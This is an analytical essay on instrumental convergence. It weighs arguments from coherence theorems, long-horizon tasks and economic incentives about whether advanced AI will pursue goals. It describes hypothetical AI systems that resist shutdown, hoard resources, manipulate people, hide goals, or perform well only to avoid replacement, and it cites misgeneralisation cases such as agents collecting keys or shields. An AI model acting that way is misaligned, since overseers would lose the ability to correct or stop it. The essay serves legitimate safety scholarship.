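In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one commenter gives three reasons to expect AI systems to protect their preferences anyway: people roughly do so, nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't, and current systems already seem to do so a bit. If these claims are true, they are a better basis for prediction than a principle of rationality, because they concern the systems that people are likely to build. But they have to be tested as claims about engineering, and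 a prediction based on them no longer depends much on the claim that goal preservation would serve most goals.

### Extreme resources compared with what

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions even the claim that acquiring vast resources would be useful for most goals. On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom's argument therefore requires that trying to acquire extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin asks what "promotes" means in this claim.

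Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only compared with some particular alternative. It is natural to say that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires something to compare the action with. One suggestion is to compare it with doing nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything at all. Doing nothing should therefore count as promoting his goal, but it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin finds similar problems with other fixed points of comparison.

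This changes what we should infer from a claim about reasons. Whatever a man called Brett wants, he probably has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. That reason would make him a threat only if he often had to choose between the two.

Sharadin applies the same test to resources. For almost any goal, acquiring extreme resources is better than acquiring none, but an agent will seldom have only those two options, and we could ensure that it has others by giving every agent a moderate income. Sharadin argues against the far more worrying claim that extreme resources are better than moderate ones for almost any goal. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a dollar is as good as a million. He argues that Bostrom's argument also fails on a rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to matching it.

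Bostrom's paper suggests a reply. He argues that a superintelligence that cares only about one small region, such as its home planet, could still use resources from elsewhere to calculate better ways of running the region and to build stronger defences around it. Each addition might help only slightly, but he expects acquiring more to keep getting easier. For a strict maximiser with plenty of time, then, there are few goals that moderate resources would serve *exactly* as well as extreme ones. Even in the gum example, a million dollars might help a little, because the buyer could pay someone to open the shop if it were shut.

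The reply succeeds only for some agents. Sharadin wants his gum right now, and fetching the million would take too long. He also suspects that reasons to acquire extreme resources, where they exist, are usually so weak that any competing reason would outweigh them. To answer both points, Bostrom needs an agent that has a lot of time, can get resources easily, and values nothing that acquiring them would damage. The first two conditions fall under breadth. The third concerns what the agent wants, and neither Goal Realization nor the agency premise guarantees it.

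### What better reasoning adds

Bostrom's best defence of the step from usefulness to behaviour is that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise useful means. An agent that preferred outcomes 2 and 3 might still let its operators switch it off if it did not understand that it could not reach those outcomes once it was off. A more intelligent agent with the same goal would not make this mistake.

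This is also why greater ability can make an agent easier to predict in one respect. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing against a very strong chess program. Because the program plays much better than you, you can't predict its next move, but you can predict that it will win. As with the tax return, we can recognise an agent's means without knowing its purpose. In an example from Arbital, a traveller lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. She may not know what it makes, but she can reasonably conclude that someone built it to make something.

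So if a system has a final goal and acts on it, Bostrom is right to expect it to find and use more of the available means as it becomes more intelligent. His point supports part of the action component of the agency premise, because it explains why a system already guided by a goal will pursue it more effectively. It also gives some support to breadth, since a system that understands more of the world will see more of its options. But it doesn't show that the system will pursue its goal over a longer period, or that it will gain access to anything its operators have successfully kept out of its reach.

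A more intelligent agent is better at finding ways to achieve its goals, but also at recognising costs, risks and gentler alternatives. If Thorstad became much cleverer, he would think of better ways to rob the bank, but he would also see more clearly whom the robbery would hurt. We should expect his behaviour to follow the balance of his reasons more closely, so he would become more likely to steal only if that balance already favoured theft.

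The fact that an action would serve a goal also does not show that a system has that goal, or that it will take the action if it recognises this. A chess commentator may see the winning move before either player does, but she does not play it because it is not her game. With ten more years of study, she would find such moves faster but still would not play them.

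## Whether capability by itself brings goal pursuit

A chess commentator can find the winning move without trying to win. There are two arguments that a machine, unlike the commentator, would pursue goals once it became capable enough, even if nobody meant to give it any. The first is that a very capable system must have consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones would lead it to lose things it values. The second is that engineers cannot train a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks without also training it to pursue outcomes.

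### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers bicycle A to bicycle B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any bicycle for one it likes better. It starts with bicycle A, and a dealer offers it C. It prefers C to A, so it pays $1 and swaps. The dealer then offers B for C, and the agent pays another dollar. Finally, it pays a third dollar to swap B for A. It now has its original bicycle and $3 less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

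Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent's preferences don't fit any scale of value, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

The money pump works only if the agent keeps these preferences throughout, cares about the money, and does not foresee the last swap and therefore refuse the first. A baggage carousel uses electricity to carry suitcases back to where they began, but it is not being exploited, because it has no preferences about where they go.

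Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the argument that people in AI safety have built on examples like this:

1. There are theorems which state that, unless an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
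2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, their preferences will fit the maximisation of expected utility.

People who use this argument typically add that such agents will probably look goal-directed, seek power and resist being shut down.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) argues against three claims that would together let us predict what AI will do. As Riley Harris summarises them, the claims are that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility. Bales argues that all three are false.

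The bicycle example gives some reason to doubt the first claim. An agent with circular preferences loses nothing unless a dealer makes it the right offers in the right order. If that never happens, neither the agent nor its engineers have much reason to remove the flaw. We should expect a capable system to lack the weaknesses that regularly cause it losses, but it may still have others. The other two claims raise harder problems.

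### What the theorems assume

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem about expected utility. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. If a lottery L gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, outcome x₂ with probability p₂, and so on, its expected utility is

U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where u gives each outcome a number. According to the theorem, there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher U if, and only if, its preferences satisfy four axioms:

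- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. The agent with the bicycles violates this axiom.
- Independence. If it prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
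- Continuity. If it prefers ten dollars to five, and five dollars to a broken leg, it will choose the ten over the five when the ten comes with a small enough risk of a broken leg. If the risk is large enough, it will choose the five.

Thornley points out that this theorem does not refer to exploitation or dominated strategies. Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, does not either. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. They show, for example, that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

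Anyone who wants to derive expected utility from the premise that losing things is bad has to argue for each axiom separately. Thornley traces the claim that this derivation works to another Omohundro paper, from 2007, and objects that it omits Completeness and Continuity. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but he says the ones for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume Completeness. Much of the case therefore depends on whether an advanced agent would have complete preferences.

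### Preferences with gaps

An agent that always has to choose something can still have incomplete preferences, because it can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Thornley tells the two cases apart by making one option slightly better. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap, and Completeness rules it out.

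A money pump can exploit people with gaps in their preferences. Suppose the woman has the egg and a dollar, and a dealer offers her the album for both. She might accept, since she doesn't prefer what she has. The dealer then offers her the egg, without the dollar, for the album. She might accept this too, and she would then have the egg she started with and one dollar less.

She can avoid the loss by never choosing anything that she likes less than something she has already turned down. She has turned down the egg with the dollar, so she refuses the egg without it and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley proves that such a policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can work out what it would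 do later. An agent that didn't know what was coming might still lose out, but Thornley would blame that on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

Thornley's conclusion drew objections in the online discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*. One commenter replied that a critic of these arguments has to argue more compellingly against Completeness and rule out other ways of deriving it. Other people use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour is consistent in some way. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem could then qualify. But this dispute over the term does not affect the example of the woman with the album, who has incomplete preferences and loses nothing.

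Her behaviour does come to resemble a maximiser's in one respect, because once she has refused the plain egg, an observer could suppose that she ranks the album above it. But on another day, with no earlier offer to remember, she might choose the plain egg over the album. No fixed ranking of the two would predict both choices, so the observer would need to know which offers she had already turned down.

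Gaps could matter for instrumental convergence. An agent with a gap between being switched off and staying on would have no preference that gave it a reason to resist its operators, and no money pump would force it to acquire one. It would still have other preferences, though. We can grant everything Thornley denies and then ask whether coherence could show that a system has any preferences at all.

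### Any behaviour maximises something

Suppose every advanced system does maximise the expected value of some utility function. Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that this would tell us almost nothing about what such systems do, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. To find one, take the entire history that a system's behaviour produces and define

u(h) = 1 if h is that history, and u(h) = 0 if h is any other history.

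Suppose we give a system a point at each moment for doing whatever it would in fact do after the events so far. It then gets the highest score available, even if chance affects what happens. A rock lying on a hillside, for example, maximises this function.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It might be just a random number generator wired to some motors. The robot isn't trying to twitch, so it wouldn't gather spare parts to make sure it could go on twitching, as a robot that maximised twitching might. If it breaks down on Thursday and never moves again, we can still say that it was maximising a function that gives 1 to the history in which it breaks down on Thursday.

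The same trick works for the agent with the bicycles. We thought it had made a mistake because we assumed it cared only about which bicycle and how much money it had. If it most values a history in which it swaps A for C, C for B and B for A, paying a dollar each time, it got exactly what it wanted. We therefore have to know what it cared about before we can say that the dealer exploited it or that any of its choices were incoherent.

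We could avoid this result by letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a given time, such as who owns which bicycle and how much money each person has. The agent's three swaps are then a mistake, and the requirement to maximise utility rules out some behaviour. But Shah asks why we should assume that an AI system has a utility function over states. Such functions cannot represent everything that people care about. A runner may care whether she won fairly, but her medal may look the same either way.

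The argument from coherence therefore assumes that the system has suitable preferences over outcomes. Shah illustrates this by imagining a world without chance, in which an AI could predict everything perfectly. Every lottery would have a certain outcome, so the theorem would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. If advanced AI would be dangerous in our world, it would presumably be dangerous in that one too, but it is hard to see how the danger could follow merely from the AI preferring A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C.

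A system could be intelligent in Bostrom's sense without its behaviour having any aim. Shah describes a hypothetical system in which one part predicts the future very accurately, but the system's actions don't depend on those predictions. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about what people find useful. An argument that relies on it no longer rests on coherence alone.

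### Pressure on preferences that already exist

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it overlooks a connection between the two ideas, since a system that is usefully modelled as a maximiser will also seem goal-directed. This seems right. A utility function that gives 1 to whatever a rock does is useless as a model, because we have to know what the rock will do before we can write the function down. A model of a chess program as trying to win is short and predicts moves we haven't seen. But the coherence theorems do not show that such a model will work well for an advanced system.

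Grace (2021) replies differently in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that pressure towards coherence acts on the preferences a system actually has, and so changes its behaviour. If our agent noticed that it kept paying for swaps that brought it back to the same bicycle, it would settle on a ranking of the bicycles and stop paying, rather than adopt a utility function that rewards such swaps. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* is consistent with both points. On its account, coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour under any definition of the term, except one that covers all behaviour. But if systems tend to become more coherent, it still makes sense to ask how coherent systems differ from incoherent ones.

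Grace's reply shows that the theorems can bear on real behaviour. A system with conflicting preferences about the world could pursue some of them more effectively by removing the conflicts. A system that was only partly goal-directed might become more so if the part that pursued a goal gradually eliminated whatever got in its way. Whether this could happen depends on what the other part is like and whether it can be changed from within. The pressure towards coherence also requires existing preferences or goals, so it would not affect the carousel, or a route planner that answers each request and has no preference about where anybody goes.

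Defenders of the argument also answer that training would eliminate strange preferences over histories. Engineers usually reward a system for results. A system that spent its time going in circles would get worse results, so training would weaken the tendency, much as natural selection left few animals that waste energy running in circles. This may well be true, and it explains why a system might come to care about outcomes, which the theorems leave out. But the explanation relies on a claim about how people train machines. The theorems then add only that a competent system with preferences over outcomes will pursue them consistently.

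If the coherence argument is sound, it would help to show that a system which already prefers some outcomes to others will act on those preferences without undermining them. That would support only one part of the agency premise, and only for some systems. It would not show that a system has final goals, because the argument applies only to systems that already have preferences over outcomes. It would also not show that a system's goals are broad, since an agent can have perfectly consistent preferences only about the positions on a chessboard, or only about the rest of this afternoon.

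### Succeeding at long tasks

Nate Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that an AI system could hardly improve at long projects without coming to want more. The AI systems of that time were poor at long projects, such as novel large-scale engineering, and did not seem to want very much. Some people took the apparent lack of wanting as evidence against those who had predicted that AI systems would be agents. Soares replies that it is more or less the same fact as the systems' weakness at long projects.

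He uses "want" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start talking about its goals if it spat out oranges, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it. A chess program wants to win in a modest version of this sense, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent moves.

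Soares argues that long projects will meet unforeseen obstacles because the world is large and surprising. A system that switched to a new target at each obstacle would seldom finish anything, so one that reliably finishes has to notice what has gone wrong, find a way around it and return to the same target.

The benefit of checking each step and trying an alternative when it fails depends strongly on the length of the task. Suppose a program arranges business trips, each trip takes ten steps, and each step fails one time in ten, independently of the others. A program that follows a fixed script and stops at the first failure completes 0.9¹⁰ of its trips, or about 35%. Another program checks whether each step has worked and, if not, tries one alternative with the same chance of success. It fails at each step one time in a hundred, so it completes about 90% of its trips. If a task takes fifty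 steps, the script succeeds about 0.5% of the time and the program that checks succeeds about 60%.

When engineers train a system by strengthening whatever led to success, they will strengthen the habit of checking and trying again, which helps more the longer the task is. They can do this without intending to build a system that pursues a goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares devote a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to the argument, called "Learning to Want". In *Resources for Chapter 3*, the chapter's online supplement, they claim that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. They use "want" to mean that a system reliably steers the world towards certain kinds of outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. They leave open whether the AIs will have anything like human desires or feelings. A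 reader's blog, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, quotes their view that behaviour which looks like tenacity "is not best conceptualized as a property of a mind".

Some preliminary evidence suggests that persistence and success go together. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports that AI agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a much harder test of software engineering. Soares would expect this correlation, but it would also appear if better systems were just better at most things. A system can also adapt well in order to do what somebody has just asked.

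### How much the word "want" adds

Soares says his claim feels almost tautological to him. If wanting an outcome just means reaching it despite obstacles, then a system that reaches difficult outcomes despite many obstacles wants them. This definition makes the claim hard to deny, but it also limits what anyone can infer from it. The definition doesn't guarantee that a machine will still want the outcome tomorrow, mind if somebody stops it, or look for opportunities that nobody pointed out, though people may expect all of this when they hear that a machine wants something.

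The chess program wants checkmate in the behaviourist sense, but the only obstacles it can overcome are its opponent's moves. Overcoming obstacles supports breadth only when the obstacles come from the wider world and the system can act on them there.

Some long tasks also require less persistence than their length suggests. Soares's other example of a long task is writing a series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. A program could do this by deciding on the ending, writing it down, and then planting hints of it in the earlier volumes. It could follow these steps one at a time, without having to get back on course toward a target after every surprise. The argument is more persuasive for running a company, where competitors, customers and courts keep upsetting the plan.

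*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier step of reasoning about AI as though it had agency and preferences. The post reads their chapter as not claiming that an AI has desires of its own. Speaking "as though" it did is harmless if this summarises what the system reliably does. A weather forecaster can talk as though a storm wanted to reach the coast without making her forecasts worse. Using that description to predict behaviour in new circumstances is risky, because the storm would not change course to reach the coast if the coast were somewhere else. For AI, the question is what the system would still steer towards if its situation changed.

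### Whether training fixes the target

Soares's second claim, for which he admits he gives even less argument, is that a system may not pursue the target its engineers trained it on. His example is human evolution. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which happened to lead to descendants in the circumstances of the time. Aliens watching them might have thought they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but the difference became obvious when people later invented birth control. Soares thinks an AI's goal is very unlikely to be exactly the one its programmers intended, and more likely to be a messy mixture of things that went along with it in training.

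On a small scale, AI systems have already learned to pursue things they were not meant to pursue. Bales and colleagues describe a system trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped it against the monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Thorstad cites an agent trained to open chests with keys, which collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He expects such errors to become less likely and less varied as systems grow more capable and encounter a broader range of environments, and he notes that no known example comes close to the scale needed for a catastrophe. He may be right about errors as crude as hoarding keys, but Soares worries about a system that moves on to harder problems than any it met in training, where having encountered a broad range of environments is less help.

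Much depends on how closely training resembles evolution. The essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* stresses that the two select for different things. An animal that fails to keep itself alive does not pass on its traits, so every ability that evolution produced had to serve survival and reproduction. Machine learning selects parameters, designs and training procedures for how well they perform a task, and no whole system has to survive for its pattern to continue. This is a good reason not to expect AI systems to value survival for its own sake, as most animals seem to. It is a weaker answer to Soares, who argues that a system pursuing a target will treat being shut down as an obstacle to reaching it, even if the system has never had to compete to survive.

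Animal breeding may be a better comparison than natural selection, because engineers, like breeders, can deliberately select for the traits they want. People who breed dogs for friendliness mostly get friendly dogs. If engineers can do the same, the system's goals could be close to what they intended, at least in situations similar to those used in training and testing. Nobody knows how far this would extend to a system much more capable than the engineers who trained it.

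Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares give vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with long parables and analogies, instead of evidence. This is a fairer criticism of the claim about targets than of the claim about steering. Anyone can check with simple arithmetic that long tasks reward persistence, but the birth control example shows only that selection can produce goals other than the one it seemed to favour, not how often engineers would get such a result or how bad it would be. Carlsmith takes a middle position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, writing that the worry about AIs with strange, inhuman drives has real force but concerns him less than it does Yudkowsky and Soares.

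### A lasting goal or persistence in a task

Suppose engineers have trained three programs to arrange business trips, and all three succeed 90% of the time. The first tries to get each traveller to her destination and has no further goal once she arrives. The second tries to earn the highest score it can from the engineers' software. The third has a goal that is years away and unrelated to travel, and it arranges trips well because it expects the engineers to replace it otherwise. All three handle obstacles equally well, so training that rewards completed trips does not favour any of them.

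Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes a disagreement among researchers over whether training will produce AIs that seek reward, AIs with a patchwork of habits for different contexts, or AIs with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The justification for each hypothesis is that an AI with that motivation would behave in ways that training rewards, so success in training can't show which one is true. Choosing between them would require other evidence, such as which kind of motivation training produces most easily, or how the system behaves when nobody is rewarding it.

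So the argument from long tasks supports persistence within an assigned task, but leaves open whether the system has a lasting goal of its own. A good trial lawyer, for example, fights hard for her client, and when a witness fails to appear, she finds another way to make the point. Next month she may fight just as hard for the other side in a similar case. We can infer very little about her own goals from her persistence, although she may well have had one all along, such as becoming a partner in the firm.

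In the online discussion of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one participant said that language models already want things when suitably trained, prompted and run in a program that lets them act repeatedly, and that wanting is a matter of degree. That is a reasonable use of the word, but the wanting then belongs to the whole arrangement of model, prompt and program, and part of the goal is in the prompt. The same model will pursue something else if it is given a different prompt. Similarly, a manager can get a year's work from an employee who never thinks beyond the current week by telling him every Monday what to do next.

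This is reassuring only while the tasks stay short. If a company told the travel program to keep costs as low as possible for ten years, and let it negotiate contracts and hire staff, the program would be in the same position as the charity's program with an open-ended job. It would then matter little whether the goal was really its own.

However, it would matter a great deal how the program treated instructions to stop. Soares warns that such a system would treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle to its plans. This follows if the system aims at a result in the world, such as low costs in the tenth year, and nothing else restrains it, but it doesn't follow from skill at overcoming obstacles alone. Engineers could train the program on many trips that the traveller cancels halfway, and mark it down whenever it keeps booking. A program that learned this properly would look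 for another flight when an airline cancelled one, but stop when the traveller cancelled the trip. But engineers cannot rehearse every form that an instruction to stop might take, and a program could learn to stop when a trip is cancelled without learning to let people replace it.

A later review of Soares's post, published with *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, lists three ways a long-term want might fail to lead to disaster. The system might also want to act with integrity and be helpful, and this might outweigh the long-term want when they conflict. The long-term want might have an internal structure that does not make turning against people look attractive in new situations. Or people might avoid building systems that carry out long projects by themselves, for example by keeping a person in charge of each stage. The reviewer thinks all three are possible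 in principle but expects plenty of difficulties with them. The first is Thorstad's point about the bank, that an agent can pursue money persistently and still refuse to steal it.

If the argument from long tasks is sound, it establishes more of the agency premise than the argument from coherence does. It supports action, because a system that succeeds despite unforeseen obstacles is doing things to bring about an outcome. It also supports possession, because by Dennett's test the system has a goal for as long as the task lasts, as the charity's program did when it ran in a loop. Breadth depends on how long the tasks are and how much of the world the system can affect while doing them.

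## Whether people will build systems that pursue goals

A travel program may work around every cancelled flight and still have no goal left once the traveller arrives. But people could deliberately build systems with lasting goals, even if such goals don't emerge from intelligence or training. Someone who pays for a very capable system usually wants a result, and may pay more for a system that gets it without further help. This argument depends on what engineers build and customers want, so it could succeed even if a superintelligence without goals is possible.

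### From an oracle to an agent

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), defends the orthogonality thesis partly by explaining how to turn a system that answers questions into an agent. He starts with an oracle, here a superintelligent AI that answers people's questions accurately. If G is any goal, the construction goes like this:

1. Suppose engineers can build an oracle.
2. Suppose they can also build an AI of roughly human ability that has goal G.
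3. They connect the two, so that the human-level AI can ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to.
4. The human-level AI takes whichever action would best achieve G.
5. Together, the two systems are a superintelligent agent with goal G.

Because the goal G could be almost anything, Armstrong concludes that anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis must also believe that oracles are impossible. He finds this hard to accept because any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions, and it would be strange if only systems with certain goals could do this and lost the ability when their goals changed.

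In chess, for example, a beginner who could ask a perfect judge about each of the thirty or so moves open to her would play like a champion. She would contribute little except the wish to win, and the same answers would help her lose if she wanted to. Outside chess, there are far too many possible actions to list, and a human-level AI might never think of the best one. Engineers could get around this by having the AI ask the oracle for a plan, if the oracle can answer that sort of question.

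The construction works only if the oracle does not use its skill to pursue another goal. If it had a hidden goal of maximizing paperclips, it could answer a question about how to cure malaria by recommending whatever led to the most paperclips. The combined system would then serve the oracle's goal instead of G. Armstrong therefore needs intelligence in the goal-free sense, as a capacity for prediction that other people or systems can direct. Elsewhere in the paper, he defines an AI as an algorithm that demonstrates an ability to achieve goals, and adds in a footnote, "We need to assume it has goals, of course." The construction does not require that assumption about the oracle, unless answering accurately counts as a goal.

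Whether or not oracles are possible, the construction doesn't establish the agency premise that intelligent systems tend to have goals. If oracles are possible, a superintelligence can exist without pursuing anything in the world, and it becomes part of an agent only when somebody connects it to a system that has a goal. If oracles are impossible, perhaps because any sufficiently powerful search turns into an agent, engineers cannot carry out the construction's first step.

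Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, with exceptions much like Bostrom's. For agents that people could actually build, he claims only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on their goals. He expects a particular team to build the first AIs by particular methods, probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to those designers that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

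The construction suggests that agents could be easy to make once oracles exist. Connecting the two systems might take little more than a program that passes questions and answers between them. People who could not build a superintelligent agent from scratch could then assemble one, if they had a reason to.

### What customers would pay for

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out an economic reason to build goal-directed systems, then criticises it. Suppose a shop owner wants to increase her sales. A system without goals could do nearly all the thinking, such as forecasting demand and writing advertisements, but somebody would still have to decide what needed doing and ask for each piece of work. A goal-directed system could take the objective, decide what needed doing and do it. The owner would be paying to automate the high-level strategy. This is close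 to Carlsmith's argument that planners would be useful.

Grace's outline of the case for risk includes the premise that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (AI Impacts, 2024), which she mainly wrote, says only that at least some superhuman systems are likely to be. This weaker premise is much easier to support, since one company with a successful product would be enough to make it true. But a later step in the same argument concerns what will happen if *most* superhuman systems have bad goals. If only one system in a hundred pursues goals of its own, the risk depends heavily on whether people can use the other 99 to control it. AI Impacts raises a related objection, that we should compare an AI agent's abilities with those of people who have the best available technology, including other AI systems.

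Grace also doubts that "goal-directed" has the same meaning throughout the argument. The kind of goal-directedness that customers pay for may not be the kind that makes most goals dangerous. An expected utility maximiser is the clearest example of the dangerous kind. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They are probably rivals if either project could fail for lack of energy, even though everything could be a red cube. For many goals, a maximiser has a reason to control anything that would give it more influence over the result.

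No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are too difficult. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for any machine that pushes towards a goal without being a maximiser, and arranges pseudo-agents on a rough spectrum. An ordinary thermostat is at one end. A thermostat with a better method of adjusting the heat is further along, as is one that also controls the windows. A system near the other end takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, which might include upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a vast mining empire. People may not be very far along the spectrum, but Grace thinks they are already enough like maximisers to be alarming. She adds that the spectrum may need more than one dimension, since a system's consistency may be quite separate from its tendency to make itself more consistent.

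Katja Grace's "weak pseudo-agents" make some outcome much more likely but behave less like maximisers than people do. One example is a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With well-chosen rules, the house would usually be tidy. But the robot would not look for strange new ways to keep it tidy, such as locking the children out, and no rule would lead it to redesign itself.

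A system that did try to make itself more coherent might fail. In another of Grace's examples, an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, running from apples through bananas, oranges and pears back to apples. Grace suspects that such failures are less common than successful corrections, but they are a reason to doubt that every small step makes an agent more like a maximiser.

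The robot with its rules can deal only with situations its designers foresaw, so it would do badly, compared with a planner, at the long projects that Soares describes. AI Impacts gives a more persuasive example, the horse, which can find its way around an obstacle it has never seen but does not zealously pursue any one outcome. Such a horse is plausibly worth much more to its owner than one that did.

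Grace concludes that economic pressure might favour systems that fall well short of being full maximisers. If maximisers tend to cause terrible damage when their goals are slightly wrong, they will also tend to cause smaller problems for their users, which gives those users a reason to buy something else. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who try to advance the company in unexpected ways.

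This protection is weaker when other people bear the cost. Suppose a company's AI system places orders, and one order in a thousand contains a mistake that does $5,000 of damage. Having a person check each order costs $3 and prevents an average loss of $5, so the check is worthwhile. But if the company would pay only $1,000 of the damage, the check saves it an average of $1 per order, so the company will do better to let the system act alone. For this reason, Grace expects the most profitable level of agency to be higher than the level that would be best for society, though she sees no reason to think it would be very high.

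The economic argument supports expecting broad goals only if customers want long-term results and give the system responsibility for them, as some probably will. AI Impacts gives the example of an advanced AI whose only objective is to increase a company's revenue. Such a system might be very valuable to the company for a while, but become dangerous to everyone else as it gathered resources and power.

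Grace's wider complaint is that nobody has quantified these arguments. The pressures towards goal-directedness have some finite strength, and a disaster would require a level of goal-directedness somewhere between a rock's and a perfect maximiser's. Someone could accept that all the pressures exist and still not know whether they are strong enough to produce that level.

### Whether harder objectives need a different kind of system

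Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that the case for risk does not require maximisers. They call a system goal-directed if it achieves some objective fairly reliably, and expect people to build such systems because people want to achieve things. They argue that the danger depends on how difficult the objective is. A system could drive a car across town very reliably without being dangerous. But if all of humanity has failed to achieve an objective, a system that reliably achieves it must find a new way to do so, which a weak pseudo-agent by definition doesn't look for.

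Jenner and Treutlein expect people to want help with harder and harder objectives. Some of these, such as preventing all diseases, are difficult in themselves, while others become more difficult through competition. If one political party has an AI system that places advertisements extremely well, it may win an election without anything worse happening. Once the other party has a similar system, the first will need something more powerful to win again. They fear that most new ways of achieving very hard objectives involve steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

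Weak pseudo-agents would indeed disappoint some customers. A company seeking a cure that every laboratory has failed to find has little use for a system that only follows familiar procedures. But a system can sometimes find a new answer without acting in the world in a new way. A program that searches through a billion molecules could discover a drug that no chemist would have considered. Its only options are molecules, so it has no opportunity to manipulate anyone. It would have that opportunity if it also had to raise money for the trials, recruit patients and persuade regulators. The danger therefore depends on how much of the work a single system plans and carries out, as well as on how difficult the objective is.

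Jenner and Treutlein could respond that people would do the rest of the work. They apply their argument to an AI system together with the people who follow its advice, and they count this group as goal-directed too. This is reasonable, since a group that follows a ruthless plan is dangerous whoever wrote the plan. But people who understand a step can, like the charity's staff, refuse to carry it out.

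The claim that most new methods involve dangerous steps also resembles the claim that most possible goals favour staying switched on. Even if the claim about methods is true, we could not infer from it which method a particular system will choose. Jenner and Treutlein accept that safe ways of achieving hard objectives should exist, but say that nobody yet knows how to make a system stick to them. They also admit that their view of how difficult the most important objectives are rests on intuition rather than a precise quantitative argument.

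Their best point against Grace is that customers may not notice some mistakes in time. They agree that people will mostly avoid building systems they know will cause disaster. But safety methods could work well up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail, or the world could get worse so gradually that nobody recognised what was happening. Customers can stop buying a product that causes small problems, but they would get little warning from one that seemed to work perfectly until it did something irreversible.

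### Selling intelligence as a service

Customers may not need general agents. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a model called "comprehensive AI services". In this model, people have a large and growing collection of AI systems that provide particular services, such as translating books, proving theorems or designing spacecraft. Some of the systems develop new services. Together, they could eventually do anything that a general agent could do. Their products include agents, but no agent has to control the collection.

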